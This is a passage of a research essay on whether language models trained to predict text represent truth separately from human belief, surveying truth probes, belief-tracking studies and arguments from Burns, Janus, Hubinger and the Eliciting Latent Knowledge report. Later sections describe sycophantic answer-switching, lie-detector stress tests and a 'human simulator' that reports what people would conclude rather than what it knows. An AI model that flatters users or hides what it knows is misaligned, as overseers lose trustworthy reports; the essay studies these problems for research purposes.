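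*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that larger models had a lower loss at every position in a text except the first, where there is no earlier text to predict from. None of these studies sorted tokens by whether they depended on facts, opinions or chance.

### People and models at the same task

Language models were already better than people at next-token prediction when they were still much worse at reasoning. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web, revealing the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, did better than every participant.

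Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was much smaller when the researchers counted only whole words, so people may have been at a disadvantage because they were unfamiliar with how models split text into tokens.

People cannot write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated human loss indirectly. They showed 54 participants a prefix and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters), and asked how likely each was. The participants' estimated loss was higher than the model's. This result is less certain than the first because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and a few overconfident answers can raise the average loss a lot.

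Shlegeris and colleagues point out that writing well requires only one good continuation, while predicting well requires probabilities for all the plausible ones. A model also predicts better if it knows the frequencies of thousands of rare names. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do well because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that they could still be poor at planning.

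The players surely understood everyday things such as cups, illnesses and relatives better than a model with 125 million parameters did, but any advantage this gave them was smaller than the model's advantage from knowing how people write. A model can therefore predict text better than people do without having a better model of the world. Understanding the world may still help with prediction, because a system with both kinds of knowledge could do better than either the players or the model.

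### What the latest gains consist of

Once a model has learned grammar and common facts, further improvements could come from memorized passages, more detail about authors or better knowledge of the world. Testing on new text helps rule out memorization. On the web pages from August 2026, the Delphi models' loss fell from 0.96 bits per byte at 447 million parameters to 0.64 at 9.7 billion. The larger models also trained on more text, and some of the pages may have contained old quotations, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of this improvement.

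Details about an author should improve a model's predictions more as it reads more of the author's writing. In the 2020 scaling study, larger models' predictions improved faster than smaller models' near the start of a text, which suggests that larger models need less context to recognize a pattern. The pattern could be the author's style, the subject or something else. To separate these, researchers could replace the earlier part of a document with another author's writing on the same subject. If a larger model then lost much of its advantage over a smaller one, the lost part probably came from modeling the author.

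*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained small models on unusually large amounts of text and found that, as the loss fell, each further reduction of the same size brought a larger improvement on a collection of standard tests. This is evidence that late gains include knowledge or reasoning, because it would happen if those gains were concentrated on the kinds of token that the tests depend on. But accuracy can also jump when the probability of the right answer rises slightly above that of a wrong one, so the result does not prove the models were learning facts faster.

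The gain from a larger model also gives a sense of scale for the illustrative 0.0003 bits that knowing the facts saved beyond modeling opinion:

| Quantity | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Change in Chinchilla's floor between the two fits | 0.18 |
| Saving from doubling a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same training text | 0.025 |
| Illustrative saving from knowing the facts | 0.0003 |

Both versions of the Chinchilla formula give about 0.025 bits for the doubling. The saving from facts, about 0.0003 bits, is roughly 1% of that. The disagreement about the floor is roughly 600 times the saving, so nobody could detect the saving by checking how close a model's average loss is to the estimated floor. The estimate of the saving is also very uncertain, with plausible values ranging from about 0.01% of the 0.025 bits to slightly more than all of it.

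Each doubling saves about a fifth less than the one before. If the re-estimated formula still held after ten doublings, at 72 trillion parameters, the next doubling would save about 0.002 bits. The same 0.0003 bits would then be about 13% of that saving, provided the model had not already learned the facts in question.

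## Whether models keep what is true apart from what people believe

Researchers cannot tell from a model's average loss whether it has information about the facts, so they have to examine its activations and its answers to questions where the facts differ from what people believe.

A trained model could end up with one record of what people commonly believe, one record of the facts, both, or a different record for each type of author. Two claims on which fact and common belief differ illustrate the outcomes:

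| What the model stores | "Antibiotics kill viruses" | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year" |
|---|---|---|
| Common belief | True | False |
| The facts | False | True |
| Both | True in one record, false in the other | False in one record, true in the other |
| A record for each type of author | Depends on who seems to be writing | Depends on who seems to be writing |

The outcomes can also mix. A model might have a record of the facts about medicine but only a record of opinion about Mercury.

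### How to tell the outcomes apart

A researcher could train a probe on truths that nearly everyone accepts and falsehoods that nearly everyone rejects, then test it only on claims where fact and common belief differ. The probe is tracking facts if it labels "Mercury's day is longer than its year" true and "antibiotics kill viruses" false, and it is tracking common belief if it reverses those labels.

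The probe could do poorly even if the model has a record of the facts. If the model also has a record of what people believe, both records fit the training labels perfectly, and the probe may pick up either one or a mixture. After a poor result, the researcher could train a second probe on some of the disputed claims and test it on others about different subjects.

A good result would also need checking, because a model could have memorized that "antibiotics kill viruses" is a myth without any information about how antibiotics work. Negation can give the answer away too, as it does in TruthfulQA, and this clue is hard to remove. *Judging by the Cover* includes instructions for adding negations to false answers, with a warning that this can make them true, as in "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." The rewritten answer has to negate something other than the misconception.

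Even a probe that passed all these checks might be tracking expert opinion rather than truth, since experts agree that antibiotics don't kill viruses. Separating the two requires claims that experts get wrong or haven't settled.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and collected the model's activations for both versions. They then subtracted the average activations for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate the result. Finally, they trained a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes"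 and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving both versions a probability of 0.5, which doesn't distinguish between them.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. For GPT-J, the only one of these models trained purely on next-token prediction, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers in the prompt. This had little effect on the accuracy of most of the models' answers, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations did not fall.

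This was early evidence that activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. But the test questions were about things like whether a film review was positive or which ending fitted a story. People rarely hold misconceptions about such things, so a record of common belief would have given nearly the same answers as a record of the facts.

The formula cannot distinguish the two records either. For the question of whether antibiotics kill viruses, a probe that follows the misconception gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and one that follows the facts gives the reverse. Both have zero loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any way of dividing questions into two groups, a probe that follows the division also has zero loss.

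When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, without representing her opinion at all.

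That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Both the correct topic and Alice's answer could be read from the activations, and the probes differed only in their random starting values, which determined which of the two each probe found.

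Farquhar and colleagues also tested misconceptions directly, using TruthfulQA questions and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt but improved when the prompt introduced a professor who avoids common myths, or just asked for literal answers about the real world. The researchers count this against the methods, because a prompt's wording should not affect a probe that detects truth. But if a model has a separate record for each type of author, the description of the professor is relevant because it indicates which record applies.

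Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help predict internet text.

### Probes trained with labels

Labels keep a probe from learning to detect something irrelevant, such as bananas, but they don't guarantee that it detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained with labels failed on negated sentences. A probe that works on "Paris is the capital of France" but not on "Paris is not the capital of France" may be detecting that the words often occur together. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that logical consistency alone cannot identify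 truth.

Other experiments create a speaker whose errors are known. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained linear probes only on prompts without Bob. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiment with a different type of network, the probes could recover the correct answers even when Bob was present. The models therefore still represented the correct answer when they gave Bob's answer.

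This resembles Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic network, whose activations contained both the true and the false answer. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep one speaker's errors apart from the usual answer. But the usual answer was also the correct one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most speakers are wrong and Bob is right. Swapping the roles would test this.

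Some later studies try to detect what a model itself treats as true, even if it is false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to the model's own answers. The probes' readings could differ from the truth, but they helped predict whether the model would take an answer back. The paper suggests that such probes detect the model's own judgment.

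*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions the model got wrong. This makes sense for studying lies, but it removes every question on which the model shares a human misconception. The assistant's usual answer is correct on all the questions that remain, so a record of the facts would give the same results as a record of the assistant's usual answers.

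### The beliefs of characters in a story

Psychologists often test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them a story in which a character is mistaken. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves them to a shelf. The reader knows the keys are on the shelf, but Anna will look in the drawer.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave stories of this kind to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, they trained linear probes on the activations of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The probes could recover both what the character believes and what an all-knowing reader would believe. Changing the activations along the directions the probes found changed how well the models did on belief questions,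 including tasks the probes had not been trained on, which suggests that the models use this information.

*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes evidence that the representation of the all-knowing reader's view is fairly stable, while the representation of the character's belief is sensitive to changes in the prompt that should not matter.

These results show that a model can represent a fact and a mistaken belief about it at the same time. But the story states where the keys are, so the model only has to track who saw them move. The forum post about antibiotics might contain only the mistaken claim, so a model would need to have learned the fact from other text.

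### Claims that people used to believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested claims on which fact and past belief differ. A language model wrote 360 statements for each of 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin or a typical radio engineer of the 1930s. Of these, 120 were false statements that the character would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Another 120 were false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected, and 120 were true statements that the character would have accepted.

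The researchers trained a probe on 1,600 true and false statements from the collection that Marks and Tegmark had assembled for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They then applied it to the new statements in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. A higher score means that the probe rates a statement as closer to true:

| Statements | True today | Accepted at the time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting truths | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
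| Past misconceptions | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Falsehoods rejected even then | No | No | −0.97 |

Past acceptance did not raise the scores of false statements. Truths that people once rejected, such as the germ theory of disease, scored 0.24 lower on average than lasting truths, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

A second probe, trained to separate past misconceptions from falsehoods that people rejected even then, was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction in the activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, which suggests that the model represents what people in a period believed separately from what is true. But the second probe may have learned to tell theories from events instead, because the instructions for writing past misconceptions asked for superseded theories, while those for the other falsehoods also asked for invented historical events.

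The researchers then had the model play the characters. When a system prompt described the role, the model answered as the character in every test of identity, but the truth probe still rated the character's false beliefs as false. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of those beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When the researchers challenged the fine-tuned model, it defended 14.2% of the false beliefs and 64.9% of the lasting truths. A more intensive form of character training moved the scores further, and the model then defended 62% of the false beliefs.

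In the earlier experiment with Gemma, by contrast, a conversation praising chakras made a probe rate false answers about them as more factual than true ones. The experiments used different models, probes and prompts, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Darwin's errors may be easier for a model to identify because so much text describes how later scientists corrected them.

Sturgeon and colleagues used today's scientific consensus to decide which statements were true. Their results therefore show that the truth probe follows modern consensus over past belief, but can't show whether it would follow the facts where that consensus is wrong.

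### Fictional truths and a user's opinion

Dies and colleagues' experiment on fiction left open whether a probe trained on real places would also identify correct statements about invented ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar test, again with Llama 3.3 70B, in which probes trained on real-world facts could also separate true statements about fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, from false ones.

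The events of The Lord of the Rings never happened, so these probes can't be detecting only what is true in the real world. They may be detecting what is true in whichever world a sentence describes, or what texts on the subject agree on. These are the same for a famous novel but could differ for antibiotics, because texts can agree on something false.

In the test of sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth could barely distinguish these switched answers from those the model had kept, scoring about 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. Some of the switches may not have been dishonest, since the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence about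 the answer.

Post-training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on the same kind of test in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Most of the probing results above come from models with some training beyond next-token prediction, so they may not describe what next-token training alone produces.

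### Questions about what a speaker believes

Chat models can also make the opposite mistake and answer a question about someone's belief as if it were about the facts. If a user says they believe antibiotics kill viruses and then asks what they believe, a correct answer has to acknowledge that belief, even though the belief is false.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the journal version of Suzgun, Gur and colleagues' *Belief in the Machine* (2024), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. All the models had trouble acknowledging that users held the false beliefs they stated in the first person. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Yet the newest models in the study were over 90% reliable at judging whether claims were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language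 models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025).

Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes the problem as a failure to correct the false belief. But acknowledging a belief is different from correcting it, and a good answer can do both by confirming that the user holds the belief and adding that it is wrong.

Next-token training probably isn't the main cause of these errors, because few authors would write that a speaker doesn't hold a belief the speaker has just stated. Developers often reward chat models for correcting mistakes, which may lead the models to correct a claim when asked only who believes it. Testing the base and chat versions of the same model would show whether post-training is responsible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also old, and current models may do better.

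### Claims that nobody knows

On claims that people get wrong, this evidence counts against the idea that models record only popular belief. What people used to believe did not affect Llama's truth probe, and the correct answer could still be read from a model when it answered as Bob. Both results fit a model that has a default record and information about how particular speakers depart from it. The evidence doesn't establish whether that default record follows the facts or the most authoritative text.

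In *Believe It or Not*, truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, which suggests that text can be enough to make a model represent a claim as true. But the documents that implanted each claim agreed with each other, and the fine-tuning included no measurements that contradicted them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether text or measurements would have more influence on the model if the two disagreed.

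Almost none of these experiments involve claims that nobody knows to be true or false, because researchers need labels to score a probe, and the labels come from people. Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels would be especially hard to provide for a system with information that people lack.

Models trained only on old text make it possible to avoid this problem, because researchers now have answers that the people who wrote the text did not. Researchers could train a truth probe on talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, using claims that experts accepted both then and now. They could then test the probe on claims where later evidence overturned the expert opinion of the time, such as continental drift, which most geologists then rejected. If the probe's outputs matched that opinion, talkie's default record would seem to follow expert opinion. If they matched the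 later evidence, and the researchers could rule out leaked text, that would suggest the model had inferred something about the world that most of the experts in its training data had got wrong.

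## The arguments that modeling the world wins as prediction improves

Experiments on existing models cannot settle what a much better predictor would represent. Several writers have instead argued from the training task that a model must increasingly represent the world as its predictions improve.

These arguments support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is that a model has world knowledge, meaning information about the world that it uses to predict text. The other is that it has a prominent truth representation, meaning its activations show whether a given sentence is true. A model can have world knowledge without a truth representation. For example, a model predicting a tide gauge's log may track the moon without having to work out whether the sentence "The moon was full on Tuesday" is true. A researcher who hopes to use a probe to learn whether an unproven scientific claim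 is true needs the model to have both.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Since people write the training text, it might seem that a model trained to predict it can never become more capable than they are. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this is wrong:

1. Next-token training rewards any ability that lowers the loss.
2. Predicting some text takes more ability than writing it.
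3. Training therefore continues to reward further ability after a model has matched the people who wrote the text.

His example for the second step is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author of such a list can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes had hundreds of digits, the author's computer could still multiply them quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product.

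News reports and the results sections of papers also contain outcomes that nobody could have predicted, including the writers. Even human error can be harder to predict than to produce, because predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires a detailed understanding of that person.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A predictor would need an extraordinarily good model of the speaker to give "mongo" a probability of 20%, and facts about the outside world would help little. His argument therefore supports the claim that training keeps rewarding greater ability, but some of that ability is in modeling authors rather than the world they write about.

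The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting text can require more than human ability, but objected that knowing the optimum of a loss tells us very little about what a limited system will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the fact that they can't succeed tells us nothing about how their minds work. Kulveit also pointed out that human brains predict what the senses will register, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. What a system learns depends on how it divides its limited resources. It might predict a person's systematic errors by reproducing the reasoning behind them, and give up on the random ones.

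Another commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. A player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time, so winning that often is not evidence of any skill at codebreaking.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant only that the task is harder than performing as well as a human does. On this reading, his argument is about the direction the loss pushes a model that has reached human ability, and Kulveit's objection doesn't refute it. But the argument doesn't establish how far the model will get, or that it will improve by learning about the world. Shlegeris and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can predict text better than people do without understanding the world better than they do.

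A model might also learn about the world by predicting how people reason about it. To predict how a news story ends, it could forecast the outcome directly, or it could predict how a person would reason about the story step by step and adopt that person's conclusion. One commenter suggested that if the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. An ideal predictor would not need to copy human reasoning, but models may depend on it for a long time before they get close to that ideal.

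### The structure behind all the authors

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which have no goals or opinions but govern the behavior of people who do. Janus argued that a model is likewise a rule for continuing text, distinct from the characters who appear in the text.

A model has to predict every author in its training data. Because these authors describe the same places and events, a rule that predicts all their texts has to capture whatever connects them. In an essay, Janus concludes that what a model can learn is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than by the ability of the best author. One example in the essay is Decision Transformer, a system that achieved leading results after learning from random attempts at its tasks.

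*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) allows that Janus may be right about this limit, but doubts that it leads to superhuman ability. At first, a model has to learn truths to predict better, such as that 5 + 4 is 9. Eventually, further improvements come from predicting falsehoods in more detail. When this happens must depend on the corpus, because better predictions of a tide log or a program's output still require more accurate information about the world.

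A corpus may also contain too little information to determine what caused it. For instance, many explanations of human psychology fit the same texts, and even an ideal reasoner would have to divide its probability among them. Scientists can run experiments to rule some out, but a model in training cannot choose what to observe. Training text includes the results of past experiments, so being unable to experiment limits a model most on questions that nobody has tested.

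*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* adds that a model may have an answer and not write it. Its example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model that had found the solution would still be unlikely to write it, because it would have learned that the problem is unsolved and that people often discuss this. Presenting the prompt as part of a textbook from 2050 doesn't help, because such a passage on today's web probably comes from a discussion of prompting or an eccentric forum.

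This last objection is about what a model writes, and the essay itself says models probably contain discoveries they don't express. But the loss doesn't directly reward a model for making a discovery that never improves a prediction, so the discovery would have to follow from other knowledge that does. Better prediction could even remove the discovery. The essay compares this to children who apply a general rule and say "goed", then learn the exception as their English improves.

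*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls next-token training a very close, though not exact, analogue of predictive coding in the brain. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register next and builds a model of the world by adjusting itself to predict better. But a tiger affects the eyes directly, while it affects most text only after someone has formed a belief about it. Experience may soon correct a brain that expects tigers to be harmless, whereas predicting a common misconception lowers a model's loss wherever people repeat it.

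*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* finds hardly any deep difference between Janus's simulators, the brain's predictive models and AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's account of language models. If that is right, the three are versions of one argument, so their agreement adds little support to the conclusion.

### The author's surroundings

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most specific account of which parts of the world a model would represent. It compares training text to footage from a camera. The "camera" is everything that turns the world into tokens, from people posting on the web to the programs that collect and filter their posts. A good predictor needs a model of both the world and the camera.

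Hubinger and colleagues use this picture to argue against the hypothesis that a model simulates only a single author at a time. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, and human behavior isn't well defined without any. So a highly capable predictor has to represent those surroundings, including the other people in them. They don't expect it to simulate the whole world perfectly, because the returns diminish. It would represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant things that hardly affect the author. For example, information about the ward would help it predict a nurse's messages during a night shift far more than information about the weather on Neptune.

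By the screening-off argument, though, a complete model of the nurse's mind would already include her beliefs about the ward. The argument from surroundings therefore rules out modeling authors in isolation from their surroundings, but a language model could still represent only what authors believe about those surroundings.

A model of beliefs alone would fail, however, when the world changes those beliefs. Suppose the nurse writes that a patient is asleep when he has in fact left the ward. She will go to his bed and find it empty, so her next message depends on where he really is. Predicting the change in her beliefs requires information about the facts that cause it. Tracking facts separately from beliefs therefore helps prediction, but only where people are likely to discover their errors. For example, the nurse could believe for thirty years that a full moon brings in more patients without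 anything in her work correcting her.

The camera also limits how anyone can use such a model, because a prompt can establish only that certain text exists, not that its claims are true. If a prompt begins "From a reliable medical journal", the model has to infer what kind of document contains those words, and unreliable authors write them too. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a web address supplied with the text is only another observation, which someone could have faked.

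### Burns's case for a truth representation

These arguments are about world knowledge, and none shows that a model represents whether particular sentences are true. Collin Burns tried to make the case that models do in a 2022 essay about contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth in a model's activations without labels.

Burns considers a much stronger future model, which he calls GPT-n. Suppose developers train it to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes very good at predicting future articles. Burns expects that it would then have a superhuman model of the world in an important sense. An article dated next June will report what happens that month, so a model could not predict it well just by repeating what people believe today.

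The example assumes the model succeeds, and next-token training often rewards recalling a past event more than forecasting it. Some signs suggest that AI systems can now forecast very well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a startup founder claimed his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Steady profits would suggest the system was more accurate than the bettors' combined opinion. But people who lose money are less likely to talk about it, so such stories are weak evidence. A trading system can also use live data and further training, so its success wouldn't show what next-token training achieves by itself.

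Burns then argues from world knowledge to a truth representation:

1. GPT-n will have the answers to some questions that no person can answer.
2. If a prompt contains many such questions with correct answers, GPT-n will predict that the next answer is correct too.
3. To make that prediction, it has to infer that the author is truthful, and this gives it a reason to represent whether each answer is true.

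The third step relies on the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues studied in small networks, where the truth of earlier claims helped predict later ones. Burns extends this mechanism to claims nobody can check.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second step is plausible for an ideal predictor. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers that people could ordinarily only guess, and the predictor starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the author can find the answers. A guesser is right half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds that the author isn't guessing. After 20 correct answers the odds are about even, and after 30 they are more than 1,000 to 1.

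But the predictor can recognize the answers as correct only if it has already worked them out. The prompt can reveal what kind of author is writing, but it can't give the model the knowledge that the first step assumes. Nobody could write such a prompt today, since it would have to contain answers nobody has. Burns presents it as a hypothetical, meant to show what the model would represent.

The hypothetical also differs from ordinary training text, which contains few if any lists of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge. An ideal predictor would handle such a list correctly the first time it was given one, but a real model might have learned a narrower rule that worked just as well on its training text.

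One commenter on the essay described such a rule, under which the model might represent what the most accurate authors would think, even about a new question, and so repeat any errors they share. Burns replied that this was likely in many settings, but that in at least some cases, such as the questions he listed, representing the truth would improve predictions further. He also guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say is true.

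In the comments, Burns estimated a chance of about 75–80% that GPT-n would represent the truth of claims beyond human knowledge, or that developers could easily modify it to do so. Most of that probability came from the possibility of modifying it, for example through prompts or a change in training, so he was much less confident that next-token training alone would be enough.

### How many truth-like features there are

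Burns listed three worries about using contrast-consistent search on GPT-n. The method was still unreliable, though he expected further work to fix that. The model might also have superhuman knowledge that it doesn't connect to language, just as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has superhuman concepts but doesn't connect them to sentences about its games. Finally, GPT-n would still learn from human text, so it would also represent what a human would say, and the method might find that representation instead.

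Burns's answer to the third worry depends on a guess that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that follow the same logical rules as truth. On a random question, it may be useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would think it is, but rarely whether Bill Gates would. Burns usually imagined two to eight candidates, so researchers would need one to three more bits of information to pick out the model's own view. He thought even 1,024 candidates would probably not make much difference.

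Burns then proposed telling the candidate features apart using questions on which people have no opinion. A feature for what a human would say should give a probability near 50%, while one for what the model has inferred should give a probability near 0% or 100%. A commenter objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, particularly if someone has deceived them. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people don't hold confident opinions.

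That test works less well if there are many candidates. One critic argued that a model good at role-play could represent hundreds of viewpoints, each with a superhuman version. An anarchist's view and a liberal's view, both extended by everything the model has worked out, could each give confident answers to questions that people have never considered. Neither confidence nor a majority vote would then identify the true one.

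Another commenter expected far more than hundreds. Suppose a model represents 100 independent groups of claims, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. A feature could treat each group as true or as false, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Every combination would give opposite answers to a claim and its negation. A reply pointed out that a network doesn't have enough parameters to compute so many features. Burns's guess concerns features that the model uses, while the larger number counts directions that the search could return, whether or not the model uses them. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any division of questions can satisfy the search formula, which suggests that the larger number matters in practice.

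Researchers could make the search stricter by adding tests of logical consistency. For example, a feature that marks "P" and "P implies Q" as true should also mark "Q" as true. One commenter expected a superhuman model's own view to pass such tests more reliably than its representation of human opinion, because people contradict themselves. But falsehoods can also be consistent with each other, as they were in the altered Wikipedia text in Krestnikov's experiment.

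### Answering as people would

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* described a more basic obstacle. As Hubinger and colleagues recount, it imagines a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the footage looks as if the diamond were still there. The model may have information about the theft, but its predicted footage won't reveal it.

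Developers could train the model to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" using cases where people are sure of the answer. Two strategies would give the right answer in all of these cases. The model could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could work out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call the second strategy a human simulator.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporting the model's information | Human simulator |
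|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty vault | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind the screen | Apparently the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training distinguishes the strategies only if it includes correctly labeled cases like the last one. But the people who provide the labels would get such cases wrong, and so would reward the human simulator.

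A human simulator needs a good model of what people think, and next-token training rewards a language model for building one. If asked whether the factory in the finance director's letter to shareholders is doing well, such a model might answer "Yes", as a trusting reader of the letter would, even if it had inferred the hidden loss from the word "Adjusted". The model could therefore give a false answer even if every argument that it learns about the world is right.

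A probe trained on human labels has the same problem, and so does an unsupervised search that settles on the human view. But this doesn't prove that the result will be a human simulator. One commenter on Burns's essay argued that if truth has a very simple representation, such as a weighted sum of activations, reporting it is much simpler than almost any way of imitating human judgment. Training or a search that favors simple solutions would then tend to find the truth.

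The commenter thought truth would more likely than not have such a simple representation, at least until some time after models surpass people. But the commenter saw less reason to expect this for things that a model understands and people don't. People have written little or nothing about such things, so next-token training would do little to connect the model's information about them to sentences a person could ask about.
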